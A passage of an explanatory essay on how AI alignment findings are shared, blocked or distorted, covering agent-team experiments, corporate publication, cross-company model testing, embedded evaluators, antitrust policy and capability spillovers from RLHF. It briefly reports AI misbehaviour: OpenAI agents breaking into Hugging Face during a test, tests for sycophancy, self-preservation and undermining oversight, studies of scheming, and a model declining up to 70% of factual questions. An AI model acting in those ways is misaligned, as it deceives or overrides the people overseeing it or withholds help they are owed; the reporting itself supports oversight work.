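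This doesn't necessarily contradict the April result, because the five human ideas increased variety only briefly. Teams with five ideas started with an entropy of 1.9 bits, compared with 1.5 for teams that shared one idea, but the advantage was gone within about 20 methods. In the second half of the run, all three types of team had an entropy of around 0.4 bits. The researchers calculated entropy over eleven consecutive methods, and if ten of them belong to one family and one to another, it is 0.44 bits. The August experiment therefore shows that a varied start didn't help when the agents soon abandoned it, but not what would have happened if they had kept pursuing different approaches, as the directed agents in April did.

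The kind of guidance may explain why. The April agents got vague directions and could develop them as they learned. In August, each agent got a detailed method that it had to implement first but could drop if something else worked better. The April researchers had found during development that specific ideas chosen in advance led to much worse results than vague directions, partly because many ideas that sounded good didn't work.

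The problems differed too. The August agents had a detailed survey of published remedies, and several of the failures had an obvious leading approach. If people can identify a good approach early, they lose little by focusing on it, as Boudreau and Lakhani's programming contest suggested. In April, the best published method had recovered only 23% of the gap, so there was more to gain from trying other approaches.

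Another experiment in August is more favourable to variety. Chen and colleagues reran two problems but let agents test a method only if an AI judge rated it surprising enough. The best score rose from 23% to 34% on sycophancy and stayed at 41% on power seeking. In Petri's simulated conversations, the unusual sycophancy method did worse than the ordinary one, while the unusual power-seeking method did much better. These were also single runs, so they show at most that pushing agents away from familiar methods needn't lower the score.

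I think the more plausible explanation for the two studies' results is that lasting variety helps when the known methods are poor and matters less when the literature already contains a good one. This would be wrong if April's directed team was simply lucky, and one team of each kind is too few to rule that out.

### Larger tests on other tasks

Both Anthropic teams released their code, but no independent replication seems to have appeared yet. Other groups have since run larger experiments on sharing between agents, though not on alignment problems. Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, compared teams of identical agents that shared a log with equal numbers of agents working alone. The agents played 25 small computer games whose rules they had to work out. Teams of five completed 8.0% of games, while the best of five independent agents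 completed 2.2%. It took 33 independent agents to match the team.

Twenty team runs and 64 single-agent runs per game are far stronger evidence than one run with a forum and one without. But the gain in completed games came from only four of the 25 games. Sharing also had a downside at the start, and when each agent had only a fifth of its usual allowance of moves, the team did worse than one agent with a full allowance. On a set of computer tasks where feedback didn't reliably show which partial solution was better, two sharing agents did no better than two independent ones.

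Park and colleagues also describe how a team used an idea that had stalled. The task was to pack irregular pieces into a rectangle. One agent suggested in a message that each piece go where it would touch the most occupied squares, but its own program was too slow to benefit. A second agent rebuilt the method from the message, without reading the first agent's code, and made it fast enough to work. A third then improved the scoring rule. The team's final score was 0.945, while the best of 60 agents working alone reached 0.883. A paper that reported only successful methods might never have mentioned the first agent's idea.

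These teams had rules against copying too soon. Each agent had to claim a different approach before it began. It could adopt a teammate's method only when that method was clearly better, and even then it had to keep some variation of its own. The results therefore show the value of sharing combined with deliberate variety. *AReaL-RSI* (2026) separates the two in a smaller test on making code run faster. Sharing alone beat independent work in five of seven comparisons, while sharing combined with specialised roles did best in all seven.

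Teams don't keep improving as they get bigger. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, tested 12 tasks, including mathematical proofs and chip programming. Each team had its own forum and worked separately from the others. With 100 agents in total, the best of ten teams of ten beat the best of 100 independent agents on 10 of the 12 tasks. The ten small teams also beat one team of 100 on all four tasks where the researchers tried a team that large.

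A short calculation explains why small teams did well. If scores follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ*, the expected best of *N* independent attempts is

*μ* + *σ* × *a*(*N*)

where *a*(*N*) is about 1.54 for 10 attempts and 2.51 for 100. On one machine-learning task, single agents averaged 52.1 with a standard deviation of 11.8, and teams of ten averaged 79.0 with a standard deviation of 8.5. The expected best of 100 agents is therefore 52.1 + 11.8 × 2.51, or about 82, while the expected best of ten teams is 79.0 + 8.5 × 1.54, or about 92. Sharing raised the average by more than the smaller number of attempts cost. One team of 100 gets only a single attempt, so it can't benefit from luck in this way.

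Copying is a likely reason the very large teams stopped improving. In one run, six of eight teammates resubmitted another agent's new best solution within ten minutes. Copying helps a small team catch up, but it can leave a hundred agents on a large team refining the same solution. The evidence on large teams is thin, with one to five runs per size. Their forum index also listed only the newest and unread posts, so some of the decline may have come from agents missing older findings.

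In *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026), a team of four communicating agents did 13% better than independent agents on one task and slightly worse on another. The team's progress still flattened out, and another 30 proposals per agent improved its result by only 1.4%.

### From copies of one model to human groups

The agents in these experiments are copies of one model with the same training, so they tend to prefer the same ideas and have less to teach each other than people from different fields do. They can also use a teammate's code straight away because they have the same skills as the agent that wrote it, whereas a human group may need months to learn enough to use an unfamiliar method. Findings therefore probably pass between human groups less easily than these experiments suggest, and a newcomer with a different background may add more.

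Agents also don't need publications or jobs, so those in the Anthropic studies had no reason to keep quiet as some of Collins's laser builders did. But instructions can affect how much agents share. In *Athanor* (2026), four agents worked to improve a language model after its initial training. For almost 16 hours they read each other's files but wrote no notes for their teammates and took no trained models from each other. Then the operator told them that the final result would be the team's joint submission. They started sharing without further prompting, and within six hours of one agent first using a new technique, all four were using it. The study had no comparison team that worked without this message, but the timing suggests that the stated goal mattered. Human funders could similarly reward a group for results that others use, although people would still have their own careers to consider.

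The biggest difference from human alignment research is that agents in the April study could use a score to find out within hours whether a teammate's method had worked, so the team could safely build on it. Most alignment researchers can't do this, so copying another group's method could spread a mistake. Park's result suggests that sharing helps much less on tasks with poor feedback. The Anthropic studies are most relevant to human work on well-defined engineering problems, and least relevant to deciding which problems matter.

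Reading also takes agents less time. Nine agents can search every log and failed experiment their teammates produce, while a person who tried to do the same for a whole field would have no time left for research. So the success of full local copies doesn't mean that human groups should send each other everything. But failed experiments would be more useful to people if groups kept them in a form others could browse, since a researcher can't search for a result she doesn't know exists.

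The finding most likely to carry over to human researchers is that several small teams can do better than one large one. Bernstein, Shore and Lazer's experiment with occasional contact also suggests this. In both cases the reason is that copying reduces variety, which can happen whether the researchers are people or AI agents. The best team size probably does depend on which they are. People bring more varied ideas to a team than copies of one model do, so a human team may be able to grow larger before its members all end up on the same approach.

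Researchers could test this by rerunning the April experiment with agents built on models from different companies. If a mixed team kept pursuing varied ideas without assigned directions, that would suggest the undirected team converged mainly because its members were copies of the same model. If the mixed team converged just as fast, the forum would be the more likely cause, and human groups would have more reason to worry about sharing too early.

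## What keeps findings from spreading or being used?

Human researchers, unlike AI agents, have to consider their employers, rivals and careers before they share a result. When they do publish, the people who could use the work may not see it or may have good reason to doubt it.

### Findings that stay inside companies

Around 2022, as AI companies began turning their research into products, they became stricter about what staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. Most of the reviewers' comments were about how the work would look, not whether it was right. Researchers also avoided projects they expected reviewers to block, so a count of blocked papers would understate the effect of the reviews.

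This account comes from one anonymous person, and others had a better experience. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, told Transformer that he was fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he thought this would be harder now. OpenAI also published its persona study, which showed how easily bad training data could misalign its own model. So the review doesn't stop all unflattering research, but nobody outside OpenAI knows how much it blocks.

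Selective publication can mislead readers even if every published paper is accurate. A former OpenAI researcher told a magazine that claims about how good AI will be were held to a much lower standard than claims about its downsides. Suppose a company tests 20 safeguards, and half of them work. If it publishes 80% of the successes and 30% of the failures, readers see eight successes and three failures. They will think that about 73% of the safeguards work, rather than 50%.

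Some secrecy is reasonable. Companies have to protect customers' data and fix security holes before describing them, and they hold back some research because others could misuse it. But an outsider can't tell whether a paper was withheld for these reasons or because it would embarrass the company.

Researchers also leave negative results unpublished without pressure from lawyers. In 2014, Annie Franco, Neil Malhotra and Gabor Simonovits studied 221 social science experiments run through a shared programme that kept a record of every experiment, so they could identify the unpublished ones. Strong results were 40 percentage points more likely to be published than null results, and 60 points more likely to be written up. Most of the unpublished studies had therefore never been submitted to a journal.

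Alignment has no such register, so nobody can do the same count. Google DeepMind's report of disappointing results with sparse autoencoders shows that a large laboratory will sometimes publish a failure, but it is easy to interest people in the failure of a popular method. A student who spends three weeks on an idea that doesn't work has much less reason to write it up. Losing such reports might not matter much, because an experiment can fail through a coding mistake, and a careless report could put others off a good method. Releasing the code with a short note would let readers check for such mistakes.

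### Why companies publish anyway

Companies are usually thought to publish research because their scientists want them to. Some scientists accept lower pay for a job that lets them publish. *Bread Upon the Waters* (Shvadron, 2025) offers another reason: outsiders build on what a company publishes, and the company can then use their work.

The study covers the papers and patents of listed US companies from 1990 to 2012, in all sciences. The companies' patents directly cited only 7% of their own papers, and indirectly cited another 33% through outside research that had built on them. For example, two IBM researchers discovered the first high-temperature superconductor in 1986. IBM cited their paper in 16 patents, worth an estimated $146 million to the company. Scientists elsewhere cited it in 6,166 papers, and another 563 IBM patents, worth an estimated $1.9 billion, drew on the research that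 followed. However, IBM might have made some of these inventions anyway, and few corporate papers are as famous as this one.

An exciting finding attracts outside researchers and also makes the company invest more, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the value of follow-on research. Shvadron avoided this problem by using printed journals, where chance largely determined which papers shared an issue. Readers who picked up an issue for a famous scientist's paper also saw the others, so a company's paper could attract more follow-on research just because it appeared in the same issue. Shvadron found that more follow-on research led companies to invest more in science, improved their patenting and helped them keep more of their researchers. The last result is reassuring for managers who worry that publishing helps rivals poach staff.

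The method assumes that a paper's famous neighbours in an issue affected the company only through outside research. That could be wrong if they also drew the company's own managers to the paper. The data also end before most AI research moved to preprints, which aren't published in issues.

Shvadron found larger benefits in new fields and for companies with their own research skills, and frontier laboratories fit both descriptions. They rarely earn money directly from an alignment method, but publishing it gets them free testing and improvements. After Anthropic published its attribution graphs, other groups extended them to images and worked on automating the slowest steps. Companies therefore have a good reason to publish methods, but much less reason to publish evidence that a product is unsafe, because most of the follow-on work would be more bad news. Outsiders shouldn't assume that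 a company that publishes many alignment papers is equally open about its failures.

### Racing to be first

Scientists get most of the credit for a discovery by publishing it first, so they may hide unfinished work from competitors or rush to complete it. Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein studied this among biologists who work out the three-dimensional structures of proteins and deposit them in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The archive records when a team collected its data, when it submitted the structure, and how good the structure is by standard metrics, so Hill and Stein could measure both speed and quality objectively.

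*Race to the Bottom* used what scientists already knew about each protein to predict how much attention its structure would get. More teams competed over the proteins with the most potential, and they finished those structures faster but less well. So the structures that mattered most to other scientists tended to be worse than they could have been.

Structures of important proteins might be lower in quality simply because those proteins are harder to work on. To check this, Hill and Stein looked at structural genomics groups, whose job was to solve large numbers of structures and whose members had less to gain from winning races. In these groups' work, a protein's potential was much less closely related to the quality of its structure, which suggests that racing caused much of the problem.

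Another of their papers, *Scooped!*, estimated how much a team loses when another group beats it to a structure. Scooped teams were about 2.5% less likely to publish their own structure, about 18% less likely to get it into a leading journal, and received about 20% fewer citations. If the winner gets 100 citations, the loser gets 80, or 44% of the total, so coming second still earns substantial credit. The structural biologists Hill and Stein surveyed thought being scooped was worse than this.

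That mistake could itself lead people to rush. Suppose an alignment researcher could publish today a paper worth 70 points of credit to her, or spend another month on checks that would make it worth 75. There is a 10% chance that somebody else will publish first during that month. If being scooped costs her 20% of the credit, waiting is worth

75 × (0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 73.5

and she should do the checks. If she believes that being scooped would cost her everything, waiting seems to be worth only 75 × 0.9 = 67.5, so she publishes today.

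Nobody has repeated this research in alignment, which has no archive that grades every result. Alignment researchers can also post a preprint on the day they finish. This could make racing less harmful than in the field studied, because they have less reason to fear a slow journal, or more harmful, because they can put out unchecked work more easily. Several groups published closely related papers on emergent misalignment in June 2025, and later researchers used work from more than one of them.

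When a field is short of time, a rushed paper that is right about the main point may help others more than a careful one published six months later. But in a field with few replications, errors missed in the rush may go uncorrected for a long time. Some journals have tried to reduce the pressure to publish quickly. Since 2018, PLOS Biology has been willing to consider papers that were scooped in the previous six months, on the grounds that a second team's result helps to confirm the first. Alignment conferences could adopt the same policy with little effort.

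### Models that outsiders can't test

Paying customers can query a company's released models, but outsiders normally can't test unreleased ones. Companies' terms of service also limit what competitors can do with a model. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to lift some of these restrictions for each other. Each ran its own safety tests on the other's released models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and they published the results that August.

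| Tester | Models tested | What it tested | Main findings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Conflicting instructions, jailbreaks, false statements, scheming | Strong at putting the developer's rules above a user's. Weaker against jailbreaks than OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini. Declined to answer up to 70% of questions in tests of factual accuracy, and so made fewer false statements |
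| Anthropic | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini | Sycophancy, help with misuse, whistleblowing, self-preservation, undermining oversight | o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as Anthropic's own models or better. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with harmful requests. Every model from either company except o3 was sycophantic to some degree |

OpenAI and Anthropic each published findings that favoured the other, which makes the results more believable. Each also learned how its models did on tests it hadn't designed, which can reveal weaknesses that its own tests don't cover. But each company knew its own models much better than its rival's, so the comparisons between companies are rough. By the time the results appeared, OpenAI had released GPT-5, which Anthropic hadn't tested.

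The companies apparently came close to making the arrangement more formal. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* dates this to before the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a test. According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow*, the contract would have been legally binding and would have given each company access to the other's commercial models through the same kind of interface customers use. Neither would have kept the other's data. 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, a Chinese summary of the original story, adds that the deal left out unreleased models.

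Reports differ on what happened next. In late September, Rai described the talks as ongoing. Two days later, Ehsan (2026) wrote in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* that the companies had reached the contract stage and then dropped the deal for unknown reasons. That claim is second-hand, from a podcast, but it fits the original headline, in which the companies had "neared" a deal. Neither company seems to have announced a signed agreement by early December 2026.

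Ehsan suggests several reasons why such a deal might fail. A tester learns where a rival's model breaks, and could use the model's answers to train a cheaper imitation (distillation). If a company releases a model after receiving a competitor's written warning, the warning could be used against the company in court. Ehsan concludes that only a rule imposed on everyone would work, because a company that volunteers takes on a legal risk that others avoid.

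The worry about trade secrets seems overstated, because the deal covered only models that any customer could already query. Distillation is a more serious concern, though the companies could limit how many queries a tester may make. In August 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude, saying that OpenAI's staff had broken its terms, but said it would still allow safety tests. So the two companies could keep testing separate from their rivalry. The legal risk is harder to remove, although a company that invited outside testing and acted on the warnings would have a better defence than one that never checked for problems.

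### Outside evaluators with inside access

Since the autumn of 2026, companies have done more to let independent evaluators work inside them. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that in October, Anthropic agreed to give six METR employees access similar to that of its own risk assessment team. METR will publish its analysis, which Anthropic can't forbid, but Anthropic can ask for redactions in categories agreed beforehand, such as user data and the design of its models.

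OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that evaluators may see unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo will study whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will also publish its findings.

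These arrangements go well beyond the cross-testing deal because they give evaluators access to unreleased models and the people who made them. The evaluators also aren't competitors, so a company risks less by showing them its weaknesses. But access is voluntary, and the companies still have a lot of control over what evaluators examine and report. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Accenture, which Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, and that Anthropic will pay it directly. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

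CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports a broader promise to the US government, in which SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. An audit can show whether a company follows its own rules without teaching other researchers anything. How much they learn depends largely on how much detail the evaluators can publish. For example, if METR discovers why an Anthropic model deceived its overseers, other laboratories can't check for the same fault unless METR can describe the cause as well as report that Anthropic has dealt with the matter.

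### Does antitrust law stand in the way?

Antitrust law forbids competitors from agreeing to limit competition. Two laboratories that compare jailbreaks are unlikely to break this law, but if they agree to delay their next models until the models are safer, they could look like a cartel restricting supply.

In July 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress proposed a narrow antitrust exemption, the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), from Senator Adam Schiff's office, presents the bill mainly as a defence against foreign distillation, but it also covers other security risks, including loss of control over AI systems. According to PolicyRisk's summary, companies would have to prove that they had shared information in good faith and only for security. Price-fixing and dividing up markets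 would remain illegal. An earlier version, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, which Representative Bob Latta offered in June, would also have protected companies that coordinated to reduce risks by delaying.

Schnabel and Crane (2026) support the bill in *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, arguing that companies shouldn't have to avoid legitimate cooperation for fear of the law. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also asked for a narrow waiver. Some lawmakers and smaller technology companies fear that it would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

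Antitrust officials mostly doubt that an exemption is needed. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, the acting head of antitrust at the Justice Department, offered to meet any laboratory with a concern. He also pointed to a 2014 policy statement in which the two agencies told companies they could generally share technical information about cyberattacks. The Justice Department is reportedly considering similar guidance for AI.

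The companies' behaviour suggests that the law isn't a large obstacle to sharing safety findings. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025 without an exemption. In September 2026 OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks and saw no need for a waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). The companies don't seem to have announced any results from these talks.

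Laboratories that want to share a new jailbreak or a better test for deception probably have more to fear from each other than from the courts. Supporters of the antitrust exemption can answer that official guidance doesn't bind private plaintiffs. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) mentions a new lawsuit over alleged coordination among leading AI developers to slow progress, and Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* notes that existing law only partly protects joint research. But the lawsuit is about slowing down, not about exchanging test results, and an exemption limited to sharing information wouldn't clearly protect an agreement to slow down.

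The exemption had not become law by early December 2026. Senators had secured a place for it in the annual defence bill earlier in the year (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). On 4 December negotiators were about to release the bill's final text (Eastland, *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*), and it was not yet clear whether the exemption had survived. Congress could also require some disclosures instead of just permitting them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes plans to expand the reporting of safety incidents in another bill, the FRONTIER Act. Mandatory reporting would cover companies that don't want to cooperate, though the reports might contain less useful detail than researchers share by choice.

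### Findings that outsiders don't read

Many alignment researchers post their work on LessWrong, an internet forum, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Anyone can read these posts for free, but many academics don't. LessWrong also hosts speculative posts about topics like transhumanism, and David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, has written that the site's claims lead some established researchers to dismiss the whole community as overconfident. The Alignment Forum is also hard to join. The publication Transformer reports that new members must first earn the trust of existing ones, and that working professionally on alignment isn't enough.

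Krueger asked alignment researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in ordinary machine learning venues. They said they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, didn't know how to write such papers, and were too busy. The first answer is the most worrying, because people can't know whom they would like to talk to in a field they don't read. It also fits the finding that most co-authorships stay within either safety or ethics.

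Knowledge from outside the field also fails to reach alignment researchers, which has led to complaints that they reinvent interpretability methods. Sparse autoencoders are an example, though more of delay than of ignorance. In 2021, Zeyu Yun and colleagues used a closely related method, dictionary learning, to separate concepts inside a language model. Alignment researchers took up the idea in earnest only about two years later.

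The best argument for small, close networks is speed. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who has recruited for his own team, told Transformer that he can just message people he knows but has to vet strangers. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research said that three months at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere, so waiting for a conference is a serious delay. Forum posts also get detailed comments within days, which academic journals almost never provide. Some isolation could also help a field keep different ideas alive, as in Zollman's model, if the isolated groups really do think differently.

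Researchers have good reason to post findings on a forum first, but not to post them only there. Suppose a researcher needs three weeks to turn a forum post into a paper that compares her method with earlier work. If four academics who never read the forum each save two weeks as a result, the field saves eight weeks of work in exchange for her three. But she does all the extra work and may get little credit for it, so a funder who wants the paper should pay for those three weeks. Writing the comparison would also force her to look for earlier versions of her idea, ideally before she spends months on it.

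Most of this evidence comes from interviews and complaints, and nobody has counted how often alignment researchers miss relevant academic work. A fair test would be to ask specialists from neighbouring fields whether they recognise the methods in a sample of forum posts. The test should include academic papers for comparison, because researchers in every field sometimes rediscover old ideas.

### Findings that spread but are wrong

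A false finding that spreads widely can do more harm than a true one that nobody reads. Replication should catch many false findings. Suppose researchers propose 100 safety methods, of which 10 work. Their tests correctly pass 80% of the methods that work and wrongly pass 5% of those that don't. They will report

- 10 × 0.8 = 8 real successes
- 90 × 0.05 = 4.5 false ones

so 36% of the reported successes are false. If every success must also pass an independent test of the same quality, about 6.4 real and 0.2 false ones remain, and only about 3% are false.

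A replication helps much less when it shares the original study's mistakes. Suppose half of the false successes came from a flaw in a dataset that both groups used. Those would all pass the replication too, leaving about 2.4 false successes beside the 6.4 real ones, so 27% of the replicated successes would be false. This is a real danger in alignment because many groups reuse one another's questions, models and AI judges.

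Researchers in a field can share a bias. In 2025 Christopher Summerfield and colleagues compared research on scheming, in which an AI secretly pursues its own aims, with the ape language studies of the 1970s, when several teams believed they had taught apes to use sign language. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed film of his chimpanzee, Nim, he found that Nim was mostly imitating its teachers. Summerfield and colleagues, as quoted in Transformer, warn that much of the work on scheming comes from a small set of overlapping authors who already expected AI to be dangerous. They still take the risk seriously and want better experiments.

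Funding can have the same effect. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder and Transformer's own main funder, has given more than $205 million to groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, blames the popularity of mechanistic interpretability on the preferences of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. A method's popularity isn't evidence that it is wrong, and company researchers may be biased towards finding their products safe. Both are reasons to have findings checked by people who have no preferred answer.

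Navaie proposes a code of research norms that would make such checks routine. Its eight principles include independent verification and a structured account of what remains uncertain. Funders, conferences and laboratories can use a three-level scoring rubric to judge whether a paper meets them. For dangerous or commercially sensitive findings, the code has four levels of disclosure, so that authors needn't choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. The code makes evidence easier for others to check, but it doesn't certify that an AI system is safe.

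Navaie's pilot study of ten papers suggests what would have to change. Nine discussed their remaining risks or uncertainties, but only four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and only one met the standard for transparency. In a separate trial on eight papers, hardly any gave the structured account of uncertainty specified in the code, so alignment researchers seem better at admitting limitations than at measuring them.

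That trial also tested whether the rubric gives consistent scores, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often the ratings agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. With invented figures of 88% for *p*ₒ and 43% for *p*ₑ, *κ* would be (0.88 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43), or about 0.79, the value in the trial. This is good agreement, though from very few papers. It shows that people can apply the rubric consistently, but not that papers with high scores are more often right. To test that, somebody would have to score a set of papers and then try to replicate them.

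The code also puts any group that adopts it alone at a disadvantage, as Navaie acknowledges, because the group will spend more time on each paper and reveal more weaknesses than its competitors do. Funders and conferences could solve this by asking everyone to follow it. They should probably start with the results that many other groups build on, since the field has too few reviewers to check everything, and an error in a widely used dataset does far more damage than one in a paper that nobody reuses.

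| Obstacle | Evidence | Remedy tried or proposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Companies withhold findings | Accounts from former staff, but no counts | Outside evaluators who can publish, with limited redactions |
| Negative results go unwritten | Strong in social science, unmeasured in alignment | Occasional published failures, such as Google DeepMind's on sparse autoencoders |
| Races for priority lower quality | Strong for protein structures, untested in alignment | Journals that accept recently scooped papers |
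| Outsiders can't test closed models | Clear from the companies' own access rules | Mutual tests in 2025, then embedded evaluators from late 2026 |
| Fear of antitrust law | Lawyers' warnings and a lawsuit about slowing down, though safety talks went ahead | Possible official guidance and a proposed exemption, not yet law |
| Researchers don't read each other's work | Interviews and complaints, supported by co-authorship data | Forum posts followed by full papers |
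| Shared findings are wrong | No independent checks cited in a pilot of ten papers | A proposed code of norms, tried on eight papers |

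## Does open alignment research also speed up AI capabilities?

Anyone can use a published alignment method, including companies that want to build more powerful AI. A capability spillover is a gain in AI capabilities from research meant to make AI safer. If these spillovers are large, open publication could lead to dangerous systems sooner without improving safety enough to compensate.

### Why the relative gain matters

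Suppose safety researchers need ten years to learn how to control a very capable AI system, and companies will build one in nine years. A publication that speeds up the safety work by six months and the capability work by one month cuts the shortfall from 12 months to 7. If it instead sped up the safety work by one month and the capability work by six, the shortfall would grow to 17 months. Even in the first case, some people would count the system arriving a month earlier as a harm, because governments need time to prepare too.

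Alignment researchers disagree about whether a typical publication helps safety or capabilities more. One commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*, a 2023 forum post by Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, argued that publishing is very good for safety's relative progress because so many more people work on capabilities than on interpretability. But a commenter on another post, *Interpretability externalities case study*, argued that capabilities researchers will probably find more uses for any new insight, because there are more of them and their work is easier.

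Whether open alignment research helps safety more than capabilities depends on the finding. Suppose there are 600 safety researchers and 30,000 capability researchers (the second number is invented). A finding that saves six researcher-years in each field cuts a year's safety work by 1% but a year's capability work by only 0.02%. A tool that makes every researcher 1% more productive speeds up both fields equally, so it gives safety no relative advantage.

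A deeper objection is that safety and capability research may depend on the same knowledge. Another commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post imagined a tool that explains the Go program AlphaGo clearly enough for a programmer to rewrite it by hand. Anyone who understood a network that well could probably improve it too. If so, interpretability's small effect on capabilities so far is not very reassuring, because it may only mean that the tools are still weak.

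### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most important disputed case. People compare pairs of answers from a model, and researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. If the reward model gives answers A and B scores of *r*_A and *r*_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is usually

1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

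With scores of 2 and 1, that is about 73%. The researchers then train the original model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour.

Paul Christiano began writing about reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2015 as a way to align AI. In 2017, he and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip. OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3 to make InstructGPT. In early 2022, it reported that people preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. ChatGPT followed that November and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023.

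Christiano defended his work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023). He argued that researchers need to try simple solutions before they can study how those solutions fail, and that more ambitious proposals, such as having AIs debate each other in front of a human judge, need the same techniques. He also thought the work had little commercial effect, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well and companies would have adopted human feedback anyway once it became valuable. He guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 had brought powerful AI closer by a few days.

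Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that human feedback was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as an extra $10 billion of investment, partly by starting a race between Google and Microsoft. He pointed out that in the year and a half after GPT-3's release, no other capabilities lab except Anthropic, where many of the same people worked, had built its own human-feedback system.

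Christiano's and Habryka's estimates differed less than their rhetoric suggested. Christiano accepted that ChatGPT might have raised total AI investment by 2 to 5%, and guessed that its release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. Habryka's estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He attributed at least half of ChatGPT's impact to human feedback, which would mean that human feedback brought advanced AI forward by at least four to eight weeks. Christiano gave much more credit to the free, convenient chat interface and to improvements in the underlying model.

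The evidence available at the time couldn't settle this. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 to imitate highly rated answers, and had trained its successor, text-davinci-003, with reinforcement learning. Christiano considered the difference between them modest, but their training data may also have differed. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which had threatened users in early 2023. He believed Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, but he was relying on an outsider's guess, and another commenter thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly.

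Later that year, researchers at Meta and elsewhere published LIMA, a model fine-tuned on just 1,000 carefully chosen examples, without human-feedback training. In 43% of their test comparisons, people judged LIMA's answers equal to or better than GPT-4's. This supports Christiano's view that imitation can accomplish a lot, though a company also needs its chatbot to behave well when users try to provoke it.

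One critic argued that Christiano's work on RLHF either made no difference, because other people would have developed it anyway, or did harm by speeding up capabilities. Christiano replied that getting a method sooner matters even if somebody would eventually have found it, and that any harm has to be weighed against the benefits. This is a fair reply, but getting a method sooner can help capabilities as well as safety.

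The safety benefit of starting early was also smaller than Christiano had hoped. He had expected follow-up methods such as debate to start working on fairly small language models, and he conceded he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. Researchers could have spent some of those years on methods that already worked on small models.

I think RLHF probably did speed up commercial AI, by weeks rather than years. It improved models' usefulness more than their intelligence, since InstructGPT did slightly worse than GPT-3 on some standard language tests. But the case is weaker evidence about the effects of publication than people often assume, because OpenAI both developed the method and released ChatGPT. Keeping the papers secret would have slowed its competitors without preventing the launch. Someone who thinks the work was harmful should mainly object to OpenAI doing it and putting it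 into a product.

### Interpretability and new model designs

Publication matters more when one group uses another's findings. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and copy what came after it. If a text has mentioned "Mrs Okafor" once, an induction head helps the model predict "Okafor" when "Mrs" appears again. Olsson and colleagues argued that induction heads account for much of a model's ability to learn from its prompt.

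That December, *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao and colleagues, 2022) used this research to design H3, a new component for language models. Most language models use attention, which compares every word with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the work. State space models keep a running summary instead, so doubling the length only slightly more than doubles the work. But they were worse at language, and Fu and colleagues wanted to know why.

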